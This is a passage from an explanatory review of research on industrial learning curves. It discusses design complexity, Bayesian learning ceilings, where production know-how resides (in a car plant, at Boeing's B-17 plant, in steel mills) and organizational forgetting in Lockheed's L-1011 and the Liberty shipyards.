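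Real products have clusters of different sizes, so McNerney and colleagues define a more general measure, *design complexity*. They give each part a number, the size of the smallest cluster that contains it. If a change to an aircraft's frame affects three other parts, those four parts form a cluster. If a change to the engine mount affects only the mount and the frame, the frame can also become cheaper through that cluster of two, so its number is two. The product's design complexity is the highest number among its parts, and it replaces d in the formula. The part that is hardest to improve sets the long-run slope because it comes to make up most of the remaining cost. Asher made a similar argument about slow-learning departments in aircraft plants.

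The number of these bottlenecks also affects how smooth the curve is. McNerney and colleagues simulated designs with seven parts, running each design 50,000 times. Cost fell fairly steadily when four parts tied as the hardest to improve, but with only one such part it stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply. Two plants making the same product could therefore have quite different cost histories purely by chance.

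The obvious test is to compare the matrices of many products with their learning curves. Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, wanted to do this but found only one matrix for a technology whose improvement rate they knew, so they used patents instead. For each of 27 technologies, they counted six word stems in about 100 heavily cited patents. These stems, such as "prevent", "undesir" and "overcom", often signal a conflict between parts or an unwanted side effect. Aircraft patents had the highest count. Technologies with fewer of these words tended to improve faster, with a correlation of 0.56 between the annual improvement rate and the reciprocal of the word count.

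This only loosely supports the direction the model predicts. A correlation of 0.56 accounts for less than a third of the variation, and in the patents that Basnet and Magee read closely, about a quarter of the uses of "requirement" and "fail" had nothing to do with interactions. They also measured improvement per year instead of per unit. To convert attempts into years, they assumed that the supply of new ideas grows at the same rate in every field. If it grows faster for computer chips than for aircraft, chips would improve faster even if the designs were equally complex.

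### Learning that reaches a ceiling

A power law can also arise without any search for cheaper methods. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) describes a model in which a worker or organization meets one situation after another and remembers how to handle those it has mastered. If there are 100 equally common kinds of problem and a plant solves each one the first time it appears, the chance that the next problem is new falls to 37 percent after 100 encounters and 2 percent after 400. This decline is exponential, which is much faster than a power law. If some problems are common and many are rare, the plant keeps meeting new ones for a long time, and the decline can follow a power law. Novikov concludes that the shape of a curve cannot identify the process behind it. The argument is mathematical and does not show which process operates in factories.

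Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995), in *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves*, treat experience as information that improves decisions. Before each production run, someone chooses a setting, such as the speed of the line. The ideal setting varies from day to day around a fixed average, because materials and staffing vary. The decision-maker does not know the average, but learns after each run what would have been ideal and updates an estimate by the rules of probability (hence "Bayesian"). Productivity falls with the square of the error, so that

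expected productivity = A × (1 − u − v)

Here A is productivity with a perfect choice, u is the remaining uncertainty about the average, and v is the day-to-day variance. If u starts at u₀, then after n runs u is u₀v / (v + n × u₀), which shrinks towards zero. But v never shrinks, so productivity approaches a ceiling of A × (1 − v). With u₀ = 0.3 and v = 0.2, productivity starts at 50 percent of A and the ceiling is 80 percent. Productivity reaches 68 percent after one run and 78 percent after ten.

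A job with several tasks takes longer to learn because mistakes compound. Jovanovic and Nyarko model this by multiplying the productivities of the tasks together. With the same numbers for each task, a job with one task reaches 98 percent of its maximum productivity after ten runs, while a job with ten tasks reaches only 79 percent. Productivity in the ten-task job can eventually rise about 110-fold, compared with 1.6-fold in the one-task job.

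Jovanovic and Nyarko fitted the model to twelve data sets, including ones on surgeons, insurance agents, factory workers and a steel plant. Most of the fits were close, but the basic version fitted the surgeons badly, so they needed a separate version for them. Even a close fit is weak evidence, because a model this flexible can fit a curve without describing how people learned. In an experiment where students simulated flight control, the best fit implied that the job had 6 tasks. When Jovanovic and Nyarko also required the model to match how much the students' results varied at the end, the estimate rose to 77 tasks, and the fit was almost as good. At Western Electric, the telephone equipment maker, the jobs at one plant were the most complex by the model's estimates, but the company's engineers had named a different plant.

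In a comment published with the paper, the economist Zvi Griliches questioned whether much learning works this way. He argued that people in training often know what they are supposed to achieve but need teaching and practice to do it. He also doubted that the model explained much about whole firms, where individual workers' learning curves average out and people move on to new tasks once they have learned the old ones.

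### Plateaus

The best evidence for a ceiling comes from individual workers on fixed jobs. Among 182 new workers at the Western Electric plant that mainly assembled telephone handsets, median productivity rose by 42.5 percent between the first and second months, but by only 1 percent between the fifth and sixth. A power law that matched the first gain would have predicted about 7 percent for the later one. In a British munitions factory during the First World War, workers new to turning fuse bodies reached 96 percent of their eventual output in the third week.

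Plateaus in plants, like those Baloff found, are harder to interpret. In his data for a new steel-finishing process, which Jovanovic and Nyarko reprint, productivity rose from 34% of its best month's level in the first month to 76% in the ninth. It then stayed between 63% and 79% for almost a year, before jumping from 64% in month 20 to 96% in month 21. An analyst looking at the data in month 20 would have concluded that learning had ended.

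The economist Kathryn Shaw, who had studied the steel industry, described a process that could produce such steps. A firm first gets a new line running with one shift and one product, then adds shifts, then adds products, and finally fine-tunes the work. Each stage has its own learning curve and plateau. The psychologists Bryan and Harter had found a similar pattern in 1899 among people learning to receive Morse code. Their productivity rose until week 16, stayed level for several weeks, and then doubled between weeks 24 and 40. Novikov gives the usual explanation that the learners were moving from recognizing letters to recognizing words and phrases.

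A curve can also flatten when nothing limits what a plant could learn. Managers may stop looking for improvements once a line meets its target. Random search can go a long time without a success, especially with a single bottleneck. In Novikov's model, learning levels off when a plant forgets solutions as fast as it masters new ones. Averaging different workers' curves can create a plateau that appears in none of the individual curves.

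A power law also looks flat when plotted against time. If a plant on an 80 percent curve builds the same number of units every year, its hours per unit fall by 20 percent during year 2 but by only 3 percent during year 11. A plateau is therefore evidence of a ceiling only if people kept trying to improve and cumulative output grew enough for a gain to show.

### What lowers the curve and what makes it steeper

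The search models count attempts, while an ordinary learning curve counts units. Suppose a plant makes m attempts for every unit it builds. Then

cost ∝ (m × units)^(−1/(k × d)) = m^(−1/(k × d)) × units^(−1/(k × d))

The number of attempts per unit affects only the constant in front, which sets the level of the curve. If k × d is 3, a plant that makes ten attempts per unit has 46 percent of the cost of a plant that makes one, at every unit number. The plant that makes one attempt per unit has to build ten times as many units to reach the same cost. At both plants, cost falls to 79 percent of its previous level with each doubling of cumulative output. An attempt made off the line, such as in a simulation, has the same effect in the model as one made on the line, provided it is equally informative.

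If the number of attempts per unit keeps rising, it can change the measured slope. If attempts per unit grew with the square root of cumulative output, the progress ratio would appear to be 71 percent instead of 79. This would be expensive to sustain, since a hundredfold increase in cumulative output would require ten times as many attempts per unit. If engineers instead make a fixed number of attempts each month, cost depends on elapsed time rather than output, which could explain part of the time trend in the wartime data.

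Choosing attempts well lowers the curve but does not necessarily make it steeper. If engineers can reject the worst nine-tenths of ideas before anyone tries them, each trial is worth ten random ones, but the slope stays the same. To change the slope, their advantage over random search must grow as the product improves and good ideas become harder to find. With k × d = 3, halving the cost makes success eight times rarer. If engineers' knowledge made it only four times rarer, the progress ratio would fall from 79 to 71 percent. At the extreme, if one attempt in eight always succeeded and each success cut cost by a quarter, cost would halve about every 19 attempts and improvement would never slow down.

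McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better than random search by drawing on science, engineering and past designs. They suggest making each attempt relative to the current design, but did not work out how much this would change the slope of the learning curve. Yin and Wang's results suggest that people do better than random search in many fields, but that success still becomes rarer.

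Scientific knowledge may also provide better methods to search among. In *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976), applied research searches a given distribution of possibilities, while basic research shifts the distribution. With constant effort on both, basic knowledge determines how fast technology advances in the long run, and more applied research only narrows the gap between practice and what is known. In *A search theoretic model of productivity, science and innovation*, Makri and Lane (2007) found that greater use of science went with higher productivity in 32 US manufacturing industries, while patents that did not draw on science had no similar relationship with productivity. This fits the idea that science improves the distribution, but it is indirect evidence, and we can infer little from it about learning curves in particular plants.

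Simplifying the design is a more direct way to change the slope. With k = 1, reducing the number of parts that must change together from three to two lowers the progress ratio from 79 to 71 percent. Engineers cannot always do this. Basnet and Magee cite the engineer Daniel Whitney, who compared computer chips with machines such as jet engines. Chips process information at very low power, so designers can keep the parts from disturbing one another. Machines that handle a lot of power produce side effects such as heat, and limits on weight push designers to make one part do several jobs.

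In the Bayesian model, more trials per unit bring a plant to its ceiling sooner but do not raise it. More uniform materials and conditions would raise the ceiling by reducing day-to-day variance. A better technology would also raise it, but Jovanovic and Nyarko (1996), in *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology*, find that a firm loses some of its expertise when it switches, and loses more when the technological leap is bigger. A firm that is very good at an old method may therefore keep using it even when a better one is available.

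## Where production know-how resides: workers, routines and equipment

The models of search and Bayesian learning treat a plant's expertise as a single quantity, without specifying who or what holds it. That omission matters when, for example, an experienced crew retires. A plant that depended on the crew's skill has to relearn much of the work, while a plant with the same lessons built into its tools may lose very little.

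Production know-how can reside in workers, routines or equipment. Workers' skill is partly *tacit*, meaning they can use it without being able to put all of it into words. A welder may see from the molten metal that a joint is going wrong, but a beginner could not do the same just by reading a description. Routines are a plant's shared ways of working, such as the order of operations, the rules for inspecting parts and the system for getting parts to the line on time. They can outlast any one person if others keep following them. Researchers call know-how built into equipment *embodied* knowledge. For example, a jig is a frame that holds parts in position. Once someone has worked out where the parts belong and built the jig, later workers don't have to work it out again. *Knowledge transfer in organizations* (Argote and Fahrenkopf, 2016) uses a finer division into members, tasks, tools and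 networks.

### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers can test whether know-how resides in the workers, the routines or the equipment by changing one of them, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether performance falls. Adding a second shift comes close to this experiment because it puts new workers on an existing line.

Epple, Argote and Devadas (1991), in *Organizational Learning Curves*, studied a plant that began production with one shift and added another several months later, using the same technology. The new shift gained a substantial part of what the first had learned, but not all of it. Once both shifts were running, what one learned only partly helped the other. If the technology had held all the know-how, both shifts would have shared it fully, so some of it must have been in the workers, or in habits that each shift developed separately.

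The test is less informative when transfer is complete. A new shift takes over the plant's procedures, engineers and managers as well as its machines, so if it matched the existing shift's productivity from the start, that would not show which of these mattered. The same knowledge can also be held in several places. If a plant loses its most skilled fitter and performance holds up, the fitter may still have known a great deal, because colleagues may have known the same things.

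### An automobile plant in its first year

*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) uses unusually detailed records for a test of this kind. They cover nearly 200,000 cars assembled at a major carmaker's plant over one production year. For each car, the plant's software recorded several hundred operations, when each took place and whether anything went wrong. Some of the data came directly from tools, such as the force with which a wrench tightened a bolt.

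The company had just redesigned the car for the first time in six model years. It had also rearranged the line, invested heavily in equipment and replaced individual jobs with teams whose members rotated through related tasks. After production began, the plant's layout and tooling stayed essentially the same all year. This avoids the main problem with the Liberty ship records, where new cranes and welding machines arrived as output grew.

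Levitt and colleagues measured defects instead of labour hours because the speed of the line often changed with demand and holidays. Defects fell from about 70 per car in mid-August to about 20 eight weeks later, and to about 10 by the end of the production year. The fitted exponent was about −0.3, so each doubling of cumulative output cut defects per car by about 19 percent, and each tenfold increase roughly halved them. Most of the improvement came early because cumulative output grew a hundredfold in the first eight weeks. Adding a time trend did not weaken the effect of experience. When the regression controlled for output, defects rose slightly with time.

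It is less clear whether output itself caused the improvement. Levitt and colleagues point out that a firm may choose to run a new line slowly while its staff solve problems, then speed it up as they succeed. Cumulative output would then rise along with problem-solving without causing it.

Separate audits of finished cars make it unlikely that workers were just reporting fewer problems as the year went on while the cars got no better. Inspectors checked about 15 to 20 cars a day, giving 1 point for a trivial flaw, such as an uneven gap beside the hood, and 20 for a serious one, such as headlights that did not come on. The average score fell by about 70 percent in the first eight to ten weeks. The most serious defects declined fastest, which suggests that people were choosing which problems to work on, a choice that Muth's model of random search leaves out.

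### A new crew on the same line

Seven weeks after the first shift began, the company added a second shift with different workers. The second shift started with fewer defects per car than the first shift had at the time. If all the know-how had been in the first crew, the second should have started at around 70 defects per car. Over the rest of the year, its defect rate averaged about 5 to 10 percent below the first shift's, although the gap narrowed.

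The new workers were probably not an elite group. According to an article by Chicago Booth, the business school where Syverson teaches, workers at the plant chose shifts largely by seniority, and most of the experienced ones chose the first shift.

Levitt and colleagues infer that much of the plant's know-how soon became part of its equipment or organization, instead of staying with the workers who had learned it. The main objection is that the second shift had spent a week watching the first, so workers could have passed on their know-how directly. Levitt and colleagues concede that they cannot completely rule this out, but they reply that the first shift had taken far longer than a week to build up its know-how, and that even perfect copying would have made the second shift no better than the first.

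The argument about time is weak because copying a solution is usually much quicker than finding it. A crew might need weeks to discover that one clip has to go in before another, but could show a newcomer in a minute. The argument that the second shift did better is stronger, but the start-up weeks exaggerate its advantage. During the three weeks in which the second shift built up to full output, defects on the first shift were about 15 percent higher than its learning curve predicted. Levitt and colleagues suggest that the plant had moved resources from fixing the first shift's problems to starting the second shift. If the first shift would normally have had 20 defects per car but had 23, a second shift with 21 would look better even though it was worse than the first shift's normal rate. The extra resources may also have improved the second shift's results. Neither effect easily explains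 why the second shift stayed ahead for the rest of the year.

Epple, Argote and Murphy (1996), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Microstructure of Knowledge Acquisition and Transfer*, asked the same question about a manufacturing plant that went from one shift to two. Levitt and colleagues report that Epple, Argote and Murphy also found that know-how carried over and concluded that the wider organization held it, not the line workers. Transfer was incomplete in the 1991 study, however, so the start may not be as smooth everywhere. Levitt and colleagues also could not establish how much the two shifts they studied later learned from each other, because both shifts' output rose together.

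### When workers were absent

Absences also help test whether know-how resides in workers, because they remove particular workers while the line stays the same. Across the plant, absences rose over the year while defects fell. But when Levitt and colleagues compared departments, shifts and days, allowing for the usual differences between them, doubling absences was associated with about 11 percent more defects. In a separate calculation that allowed absences to reduce the experience the plant retained, they estimated that keeping absences at the low end of their usual range would have cut average defects by only 0.6 to 1.3 percent.

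This shows that the plant did not depend heavily on any one worker. It is much weaker evidence about the workforce as a whole, because most of each crew came to work every day. Team members also rotated through one another's tasks, so they could cover for a missing colleague. The line could therefore keep running through absences even if the know-how was held by the workers.

### From a whiteboard to the line

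The plant had a regular procedure for turning what one worker noticed into a change that helped everyone. Chicago Booth describes teams that were each responsible for five consecutive operations. When something went wrong, a worker wrote it on the team's whiteboard. Managers visited about every two weeks and decided with the team which problems to fix. They might move the tools at a workstation or regroup a sequence of operations. A worker on the second shift could then benefit from the change without knowing there had been a problem.

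The published version, *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (2013), therefore describes workers as an important "learning conduit" even though they did not retain most of the knowledge. A manager who read the second-shift result as proof that experienced workers were dispensable might lose the people who notice what needs fixing. Existing improvements would remain, but new ones could come more slowly.

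The results do not show how much of the know-how was in equipment and how much in routines, because both shifts used the same equipment and routines. The company bought little new equipment during the year, so any know-how added to the equipment must have come through small changes, such as adjusting a tool or moving a parts rack. When the plant introduced new variants of the car, defects rose again even though the crews were experienced, so some of the know-how was specific to the product.

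Records from individual workstations show that the worst fifth of stations produced about 90 percent of defects early in the year. Of the stations in the worst fifth on the first shift in a given week, 64 percent were also in the worst fifth on the second, compared with the roughly 20 percent expected if the shifts' problems were unrelated. The cause was therefore often something other than the particular worker, but it was not necessarily missing know-how. Some jobs are difficult for anyone, and a bad batch of parts would affect both shifts.

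The workers also did not seem to get better at limiting the damage from a mistake. A defect on one car led, on average, to about a tenth of a defect on the next car and had measurable effects on at least the next 15 cars. These effects did not shrink over the year. The plant improved by preventing defects, which is what changes to a workstation or procedure would do.

### Bombers built by newcomers

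At Boeing's wartime B-17 plant in Seattle, the workforce changed much more than at the car plant. Mishina reports that skilled craftsmen built the early versions. During the war these men enlisted or became supervisors, and Boeing had to hire whoever it could find. It employed fewer than 1,000 women in 1941 and 16,000 by early 1944. When the plant reached its lowest labour hours per aircraft, most of its workers had only a year or two of factory experience.

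New equipment does not explain the later gains either. By the end of 1941, 69 percent of Boeing's wartime investment in the plant was in place, and a year later 96 percent was, yet hours per aircraft kept falling until August 1944. Boeing had designed the plant to make 75 aircraft a month, but at its peak the plant made 362.

Mishina's explanation is that aircraft moved through the building faster. The number of aircraft under construction equals monthly output multiplied by the months each one spends in the plant. In late 1942 an aircraft took 1.48 months on average to pass through. At that speed, making 362 a month would have required room for about 536 unfinished aircraft. At the 1944 average of 0.48 months, it required room for about 174.

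Several changes in routines made this possible. Boeing divided the aircraft into more and smaller subassemblies, so that more people could work on it at once without getting in one another's way. Templates, illustrations and better tooling procedures produced parts that fitted together more reliably. The better fit saved many hours because assembly took about 80 percent of direct labour, and much of that went into rework. Production planners made sure that each section arrived when the next area had room for it. Workers also made 12,493 suggestions in 1944, and Boeing adopted 2,380 of them.

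This is good evidence that a plant can learn while losing skilled workers, but it does not show that the know-how was independent of people. Mishina attributes the learning both to the production system and to the managers who controlled it. When a planner leaves, the plant keeps the written schedule but may lose the planner's judgment about what to do when a wing section is late. Some of the craftsmen who had left the line were still in the plant as supervisors. Boeing's planning and control staff also grew, from 200 in January 1939 to 2,960 in January 1945, although the later figure includes people working on the B-29, its successor. Direct labour hours exclude these staff, so the fall in those hours overstates how much labour Boeing saved overall.

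In a comment published with the study, the economist Ross Thomson largely accepted Mishina's account for the period after mid-1942, when labour productivity rose by about 4 percent a month. He attributed much of the earlier growth, about 14 percent a month, to new machinery, economies of scale and lessons from other firms. He also thought Mishina had shown that Boeing's managers met the challenge, but not how they learned to do it.

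### Steel mills with little new equipment

Steel production provides a test in which the equipment stays nearly constant for much longer. In *Small Steps for Workers, a Giant Leap for Productivity*, Hendel and Spiegel (2014) studied a mini mill, a relatively small plant, that ran around the clock and made an unchanged product. Its technology required inputs in fixed proportions, so managers could not raise output just by adding labour to the same machines. Output still doubled in 12 years, or about 6 percent a year.

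The gain in steel output came from less downtime, more production rounds in a given time and more steel per round. Investment and an incentive plan accounted for some of it, but Hendel and Spiegel could not attribute a large part of it to either. They think that part came from people continually experimenting with small adjustments, or "tweaking". The Swedish economist Erik Lundberg had described a slower case at the Horndal steelworks, where output per hour rose by about 2 percent a year for 15 years with no investment beyond repairs and replacements.

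Both cases show that know-how can raise output a great deal without much new machinery, but they are less useful for identifying where that know-how is held. A better furnace setting might be kept in the controls, in a written procedure or only in an operator's memory. As long as the crew stayed the same, output would rise by the same amount wherever the setting was kept.

### Long tasks and the cost of turnover

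In his 2000 study of the Lockheed L-1011, a wide-body airliner, the economist Lanier Benkard argued that the know-how was mainly in the workers, and that a manufacturer could therefore lose it through layoffs and turnover. This seems to contradict the evidence from the B-17, but the two aircraft were produced very differently. Boeing made hundreds of B-17s a month from about fifty subassemblies, so a new worker could learn one limited job and repeat it often.

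The length of a task affects how long a replacement takes to learn it. A full shift at the car plant made 2,000 to 2,500 cars a week, or roughly one a minute in a 40-hour week, so a worker could repeat an operation more than 50 times an hour. If a plant delivers two large aircraft a month, someone who does the same job once on every aircraft does it only 24 times a year. Longer jobs also have more steps to remember and more chances for an early mistake to cause trouble later.

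The cost of turnover depends on both the number of recruits and how much output each one loses while learning. Suppose that a recruit's slow start costs the equivalent of two months of a trained worker's output. If half the workforce leaves each year, the plant loses about 8 percent of its potential output. With other values, the loss is:

| Output lost per recruit | 10% annual turnover | 50% annual turnover | 100% annual turnover |
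|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 0.4% | 2% | 4% |
| Two months | 1.7% | 8% | 17% |
| Six months | 5% | 25% | 50% |

On short, repetitive jobs, turnover can do little lasting damage even when workers are skilled, because replacements catch up quickly. The recruits in the British munitions factory, for example, needed only about three weeks to catch up. A plant may therefore seem to keep its know-how outside its workers when it is actually training new ones quickly.

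Evidence on turnover from other labour-intensive production is mixed. Mishina reports that Argote, Beckman and Epple found that turnover had little to do with the loss of know-how at the Liberty shipyards. But Levitt and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Alan Krueger and Alexandre Mas, who found that labour unrest at Bridgestone/Firestone factories led to high rates of defective tyres. Equipment alone evidently did not guarantee quality. Workers in a bitter dispute may be less careful, though, so it is unclear from this evidence how many of the defects came from lost skill.

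### Automation and documentation

Automation moves know-how from workers to equipment. Ford took this furthest at its Willow Run plant in Michigan, where it made the B-24 bomber. According to Mishina, Ford installed permanent steel dies, elaborate fixtures, complex machine tools and moving conveyors so that running the plant would take little thought once everything worked. The plant was highly efficient when it worked, but sorting out the technical details took so long that the war ended before the plant reached peak capacity. Boeing, which made the similarly sized B-17, relied more on planning and procedures, and its output grew faster.

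Know-how in equipment is also tied to the product the equipment was built for. When Boeing redesigned the B-17 for large-scale production, about three-quarters of its existing tools became obsolete. Experienced toolmakers could apply much of their skill to the new design, but steel dies of the wrong shape had little further use. Equipment is therefore a good place to keep know-how when the crew changes often and the product does not. Workers are a better place for it when the product changes, or when problems are too varied to build the solutions into a machine.

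Documentation can make routines less dependent on memory, especially in unusual situations. Boeing's superintendent of tooling described a worker who switched to a hand tool to keep production on schedule after the regular machine broke down. The parts were less accurate and caused problems later in production. A written rule for breakdowns could have prevented this without making the worker more skilled with the tool. Written rules help less when the skill is tacit or the problem is new. When other factories took on mass production of the B-29, Boeing's Seattle plant sent them both engineering documents and a core group of its own people.

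## How organizations lose know-how: the Lockheed L-1011 and later tests

An ordinary learning curve makes no allowance for the know-how that a plant loses when workers leave or routines lapse. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple added one in their 1990 study of American wartime shipyards. They replaced cumulative output with a stock of experience that shrinks unless new production tops it up:

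experience this month = δ × experience last month + output last month

The retention factor δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If δ is 1, the plant forgets nothing and the stock is just cumulative output. Hours per unit follow the usual power law, but with the stock of experience in place of the unit number:

hours per unit = A × experience^(−b)

Even a small monthly loss of experience limits how much a plant can accumulate. If a plant retains 96 percent of its experience each month and builds 3 aircraft a month, its stock of experience grows until the monthly loss equals monthly output, which happens at 3 / (1 − 0.96), or 75 aircraft. However many aircraft the plant builds at that rate, it will never have more than 75 aircraft's worth of usable experience, and its hours per aircraft will stop falling. With the same retention, only faster production raises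 the limit, which is 150 at 6 aircraft a month.

If the same plant stops for 12 months, it keeps 0.96^12, or 61 percent, of its experience. Hours per aircraft then rise by about 36 percent if the learning rate is 35 percent, and by about 43 percent if it is 40 percent. If the plant had been at its ceiling, its hours per aircraft would still be nearly a fifth higher than before the halt, even after a full year back at 3 aircraft a month.

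### Lockheed's airliner

These values come from Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting*, the best-known study of organizational forgetting, which applied the equation to the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar. Most earlier aircraft studies had used data from military programmes, where output is usually fairly steady and forgetting is therefore hard to detect. Benkard points out that a 20 percent learning rate with no forgetting might fit such data as well as a 25 percent learning rate with 5 percent forgetting.

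Lockheed built 250 L-1011s between 1970 and 1984, with annual output ranging from 4 to 42 aircraft. The airline market was volatile, and the L-1011 competed with a very similar aircraft, the McDonnell Douglas DC-10. Lockheed gave Benkard the direct labour hours for each aircraft, from making parts to flight testing. The hours exclude large sections that subcontractors supplied, such as the wing, and the records are complete only for the first 238 aircraft.

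For several years, labor hours per L-1011 fell as a learning curve predicts. Aircraft 112, built in the fifth year, took 226,000 hours, about one-sixth of what the first had taken. Up to that point, each doubling of cumulative output had cut hours per aircraft by about 30 percent. Hours then began to rise and reached a peak at aircraft 181, which Lockheed completed in March 1980. If the earlier trend had continued, that aircraft would have taken about 177,000 hours. A single learning curve fitted to all 238 aircraft has a learning rate of only 18 percent and fits badly.

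### Explanations other than forgetting

A strike by the machinists' union in the last three months of 1977 does not seem to explain the rise in hours. The aircraft that Lockheed built during the strike, roughly numbers 148 to 150, fall in the early part of the rise, but hours peaked more than two years later. A slump in air travel had already reduced production so much that the strike hardly affected the schedule. Benkard tried several ways of including the strike in his regressions, without success.

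Labor hours per aircraft peaked when output reached its second high. If they had risen because Lockheed kept more workers than it needed during the slump, they should have peaked when output was lowest, since those workers' hours would have been spread over few aircraft. Economies of scale also fit the pattern poorly, because hours fell as output rose in the first half of the run but rose with output in the second half.

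Newspapers at the time reported that Lockheed was having great difficulty increasing production after 1978. Benkard therefore tested whether changing the production rate itself required extra labour, known as an adjustment cost, by adding separate variables for increases and decreases. Increases were associated with slightly more hours per aircraft, but the variables explained very little, and the effect disappeared once he allowed for forgetting.

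The table shows how much variation in the logarithm of hours his main regressions left unexplained, out of a total of 33.7. All except the simple curve also include the production rate.

| Explanation | Unexplained variation | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple learning curve | 15.0 | 18% |
| Production rate | 11.0 | 21% |
| Adjustment costs | 15.8 | 19% |
| Calendar time | 5.4 | 53% |
| A step up in hours when a new version arrived | 2.4 | 29% |
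| Forgetting | 2.9 | 36% |
| Forgetting, with experience only partly shared between versions | 2.3 | 36% |

These figures are only a rough guide to fit. Lockheed may have cut output because its costs were high, so Benkard relied on changes in output that he could link to outside conditions, such as world income and the price of oil. With that method, adding a variable can increase the unexplained variation, as adding adjustment costs does here. Benkard reports 12.9 for the simple curve in his text but 15.0 in his table. By either figure, allowing for forgetting removes more than three-quarters of the unexplained variation with only one important new parameter.

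Calendar time also fits fairly well, but only if production methods steadily worsened over the years, so Benkard rejected it.

A more serious rival explanation is that hours stepped up when Lockheed introduced the L-1011-500 in 1978. The new version had a shorter fuselage, and building two versions together may have been harder than building one. A variable that separates aircraft built before and after the change leaves slightly less error than forgetting alone. But Benkard argues that a single step can't explain how hours changed over time. They had started to rise before the new version arrived, and for about two years afterwards the new version itself took more and more hours, although Lockheed was building the same range of versions and output was increasing.

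When Benkard put the step and forgetting in the same regression, the estimated step shrank almost to zero, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a step as large as the original one. The timing of the rise is therefore better evidence for forgetting than this regression is.

Forgetting can also explain how labor hours per aircraft and output rose together. A plant's stock of experience shrinks whenever monthly output is less than 4 percent of that stock. A plant with 50 aircraft's worth of experience must build 2 a month to maintain it. If output recovers from half an aircraft a month to one and a half, the plant still loses experience.

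### Why Lockheed might have forgotten so quickly

Benkard's preferred estimate of the monthly retention factor is 0.96, or 61 percent a year. Across his five forgetting regressions it ranged from 0.946 to 0.960, so annual retention was between 51 and 61 percent. The learning rate was 35 to 40 percent, well above the 30 percent that the simple curve gives for the first 112 aircraft. Benkard's rate is higher because it measures the saving from doubling the experience that survives, rather than from doubling cumulative output. Doubling surviving experience is much harder, and may be impossible at a constant production rate.

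Lockheed's workers, who in Benkard's view held most of the know-how, repeated some jobs only rarely and could spend up to four weeks on a single assembly. This may explain why the company lost about 4 percent of its experience a month, which seems fast given that its plants and production methods hardly changed.

An unusual agreement with the machinists' union probably worsened the loss of know-how. When a job opened up, Lockheed had to fill it from its existing workforce if possible, even if the worker needed retraining. That worker's old job then had to be filled under the same rule. In a layoff, senior workers could take the jobs of junior ones, who could in turn displace people below them. Under these "bumping" rules, one change in employment could affect as many as ten positions. A job could therefore lose an experienced worker even if that worker stayed with the company.

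Lockheed's managers disliked the rules enough to provoke the 1977 strike over them, according to people at the company, but the managers eventually gave in and the contract hardly changed. The same rules therefore applied when hours were falling and when they were rising. The rules could have made each round of layoffs and hiring more damaging, but without those changes in employment they do not explain why hours rose.

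Benkard had no employment records, so he could not test how much of the loss came from bumping, from people leaving or from workers getting out of practice. He tried letting the retention factor vary with output, but the data did not support it.

Forgetting also makes the hours needed per aircraft depend on the production rate. Using his estimates, Benkard calculated that if Lockheed had built only one version of the L-1011, it would have averaged about 374,000 hours per aircraft at 20 aircraft a year. At 40 a year the average would have been 325,000, or 13 percent less, because less experience would have been forgotten. On an ordinary learning curve the two averages would be identical. Building faster also has a drawback, because unsold aircraft tie up a great deal of money. In simple experiments, Benkard found that even a modest holding cost, about equal to the interest, made Lockheed's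 actual schedule look close to the best one in hindsight.

### Missing parts

In *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012) argue that researchers have overstated forgetting and that simpler explanations fit at least as well. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s.

*Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011) describes how Kleiner and his co-authors compared the costs of the MD-80 and the L-1011 before and after strikes. Supervisors and managers take over the line during a strike, so individual strikers may get out of practice while the organization keeps its know-how. Costs rose slightly just before and after the strikes, then quickly returned to normal. The researchers concluded that individuals had forgotten a little but the organizations had not.

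A small rise after a strike is weak evidence against Benkard, since his estimates imply that even a complete three-month halt would raise hours by only about 8 percent. Strikers also return to their old jobs, which laid-off workers may never do, so strikes provide little evidence about losses from turnover. The quick recovery is harder to reconcile with his equation, which implies that the shortfall in experience would take about 17 months to halve if output returned to its previous steady rate.

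Kleiner and colleagues also built a model of production costs that includes strikes, parts shortages and the number of aircraft grounded for maintenance. Grounded aircraft matter because airlines may demand that the manufacturer take replacement parts from unfinished planes. According to Clement, the model closely tracked the cost of the MD-80, including an increase while McDonnell Douglas was raising output to meet new orders. The researchers had no data on parts shortages for the L-1011, so they used a substitute measure and again found a much smaller role for forgetting.

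Parts shortages are a plausible reason for the extra hours after 1978, because suppliers often struggle when a manufacturer speeds up. Workers may then have to skip a step and return to it when it is harder to reach. But a manufacturer that has laid people off is also training recruits at that point, so shortages and forgetting would raise hours at about the same time. Since the measure of shortages for the L-1011 is indirect, the result weakens Benkard's estimate of *how much* Lockheed forgot more than his claim that it forgot something.

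### Did the shipyards forget?

The shipyards seemed to forget much faster than Lockheed. Benkard puts the retention factors from earlier work on the wartime shipyards and a group of service franchises at 0.75 to 0.85. At 0.75 a month, only 3 percent of experience survives a year. A yard working at a constant rate would never have more than four months' output in its stock of experience, and almost nothing it learned on its first ships would help it build its last.

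Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-estimated the rate of forgetting with data he constructed from original records in the National Archives. He found much less forgetting than earlier researchers had, and concluded that the true rate may well be zero.

Thompson's records let him control for changes in the mix of ships, which can easily look like forgetting. If hours per ship rise when a yard switches to a heavier vessel, as Calship did, an analyst who treats every ship as the same product will mistake the increase for lost know-how. Thompson also tried different forms of the learning curve. The form matters because a curve that is too steep for the later ships makes ordinary results look like a decline, which a regression can fit with a retention factor below 1.

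If the yards forgot nothing, the rise in labor hours on their last Liberty ships needs another explanation, such as the disruption of winding down or converting a yard.

Thompson's result makes the high estimates of forgetting in shipyards hard to rely on. It is much weaker evidence about the L-1011, because wartime yards worked at a high rate for most of their short lives, while Lockheed kept its line going for 14 years with a deep slump in the middle. A retention factor of 0.96 would have had little effect on the yards during a few busy years and would have been hard to detect.

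### The automobile plant

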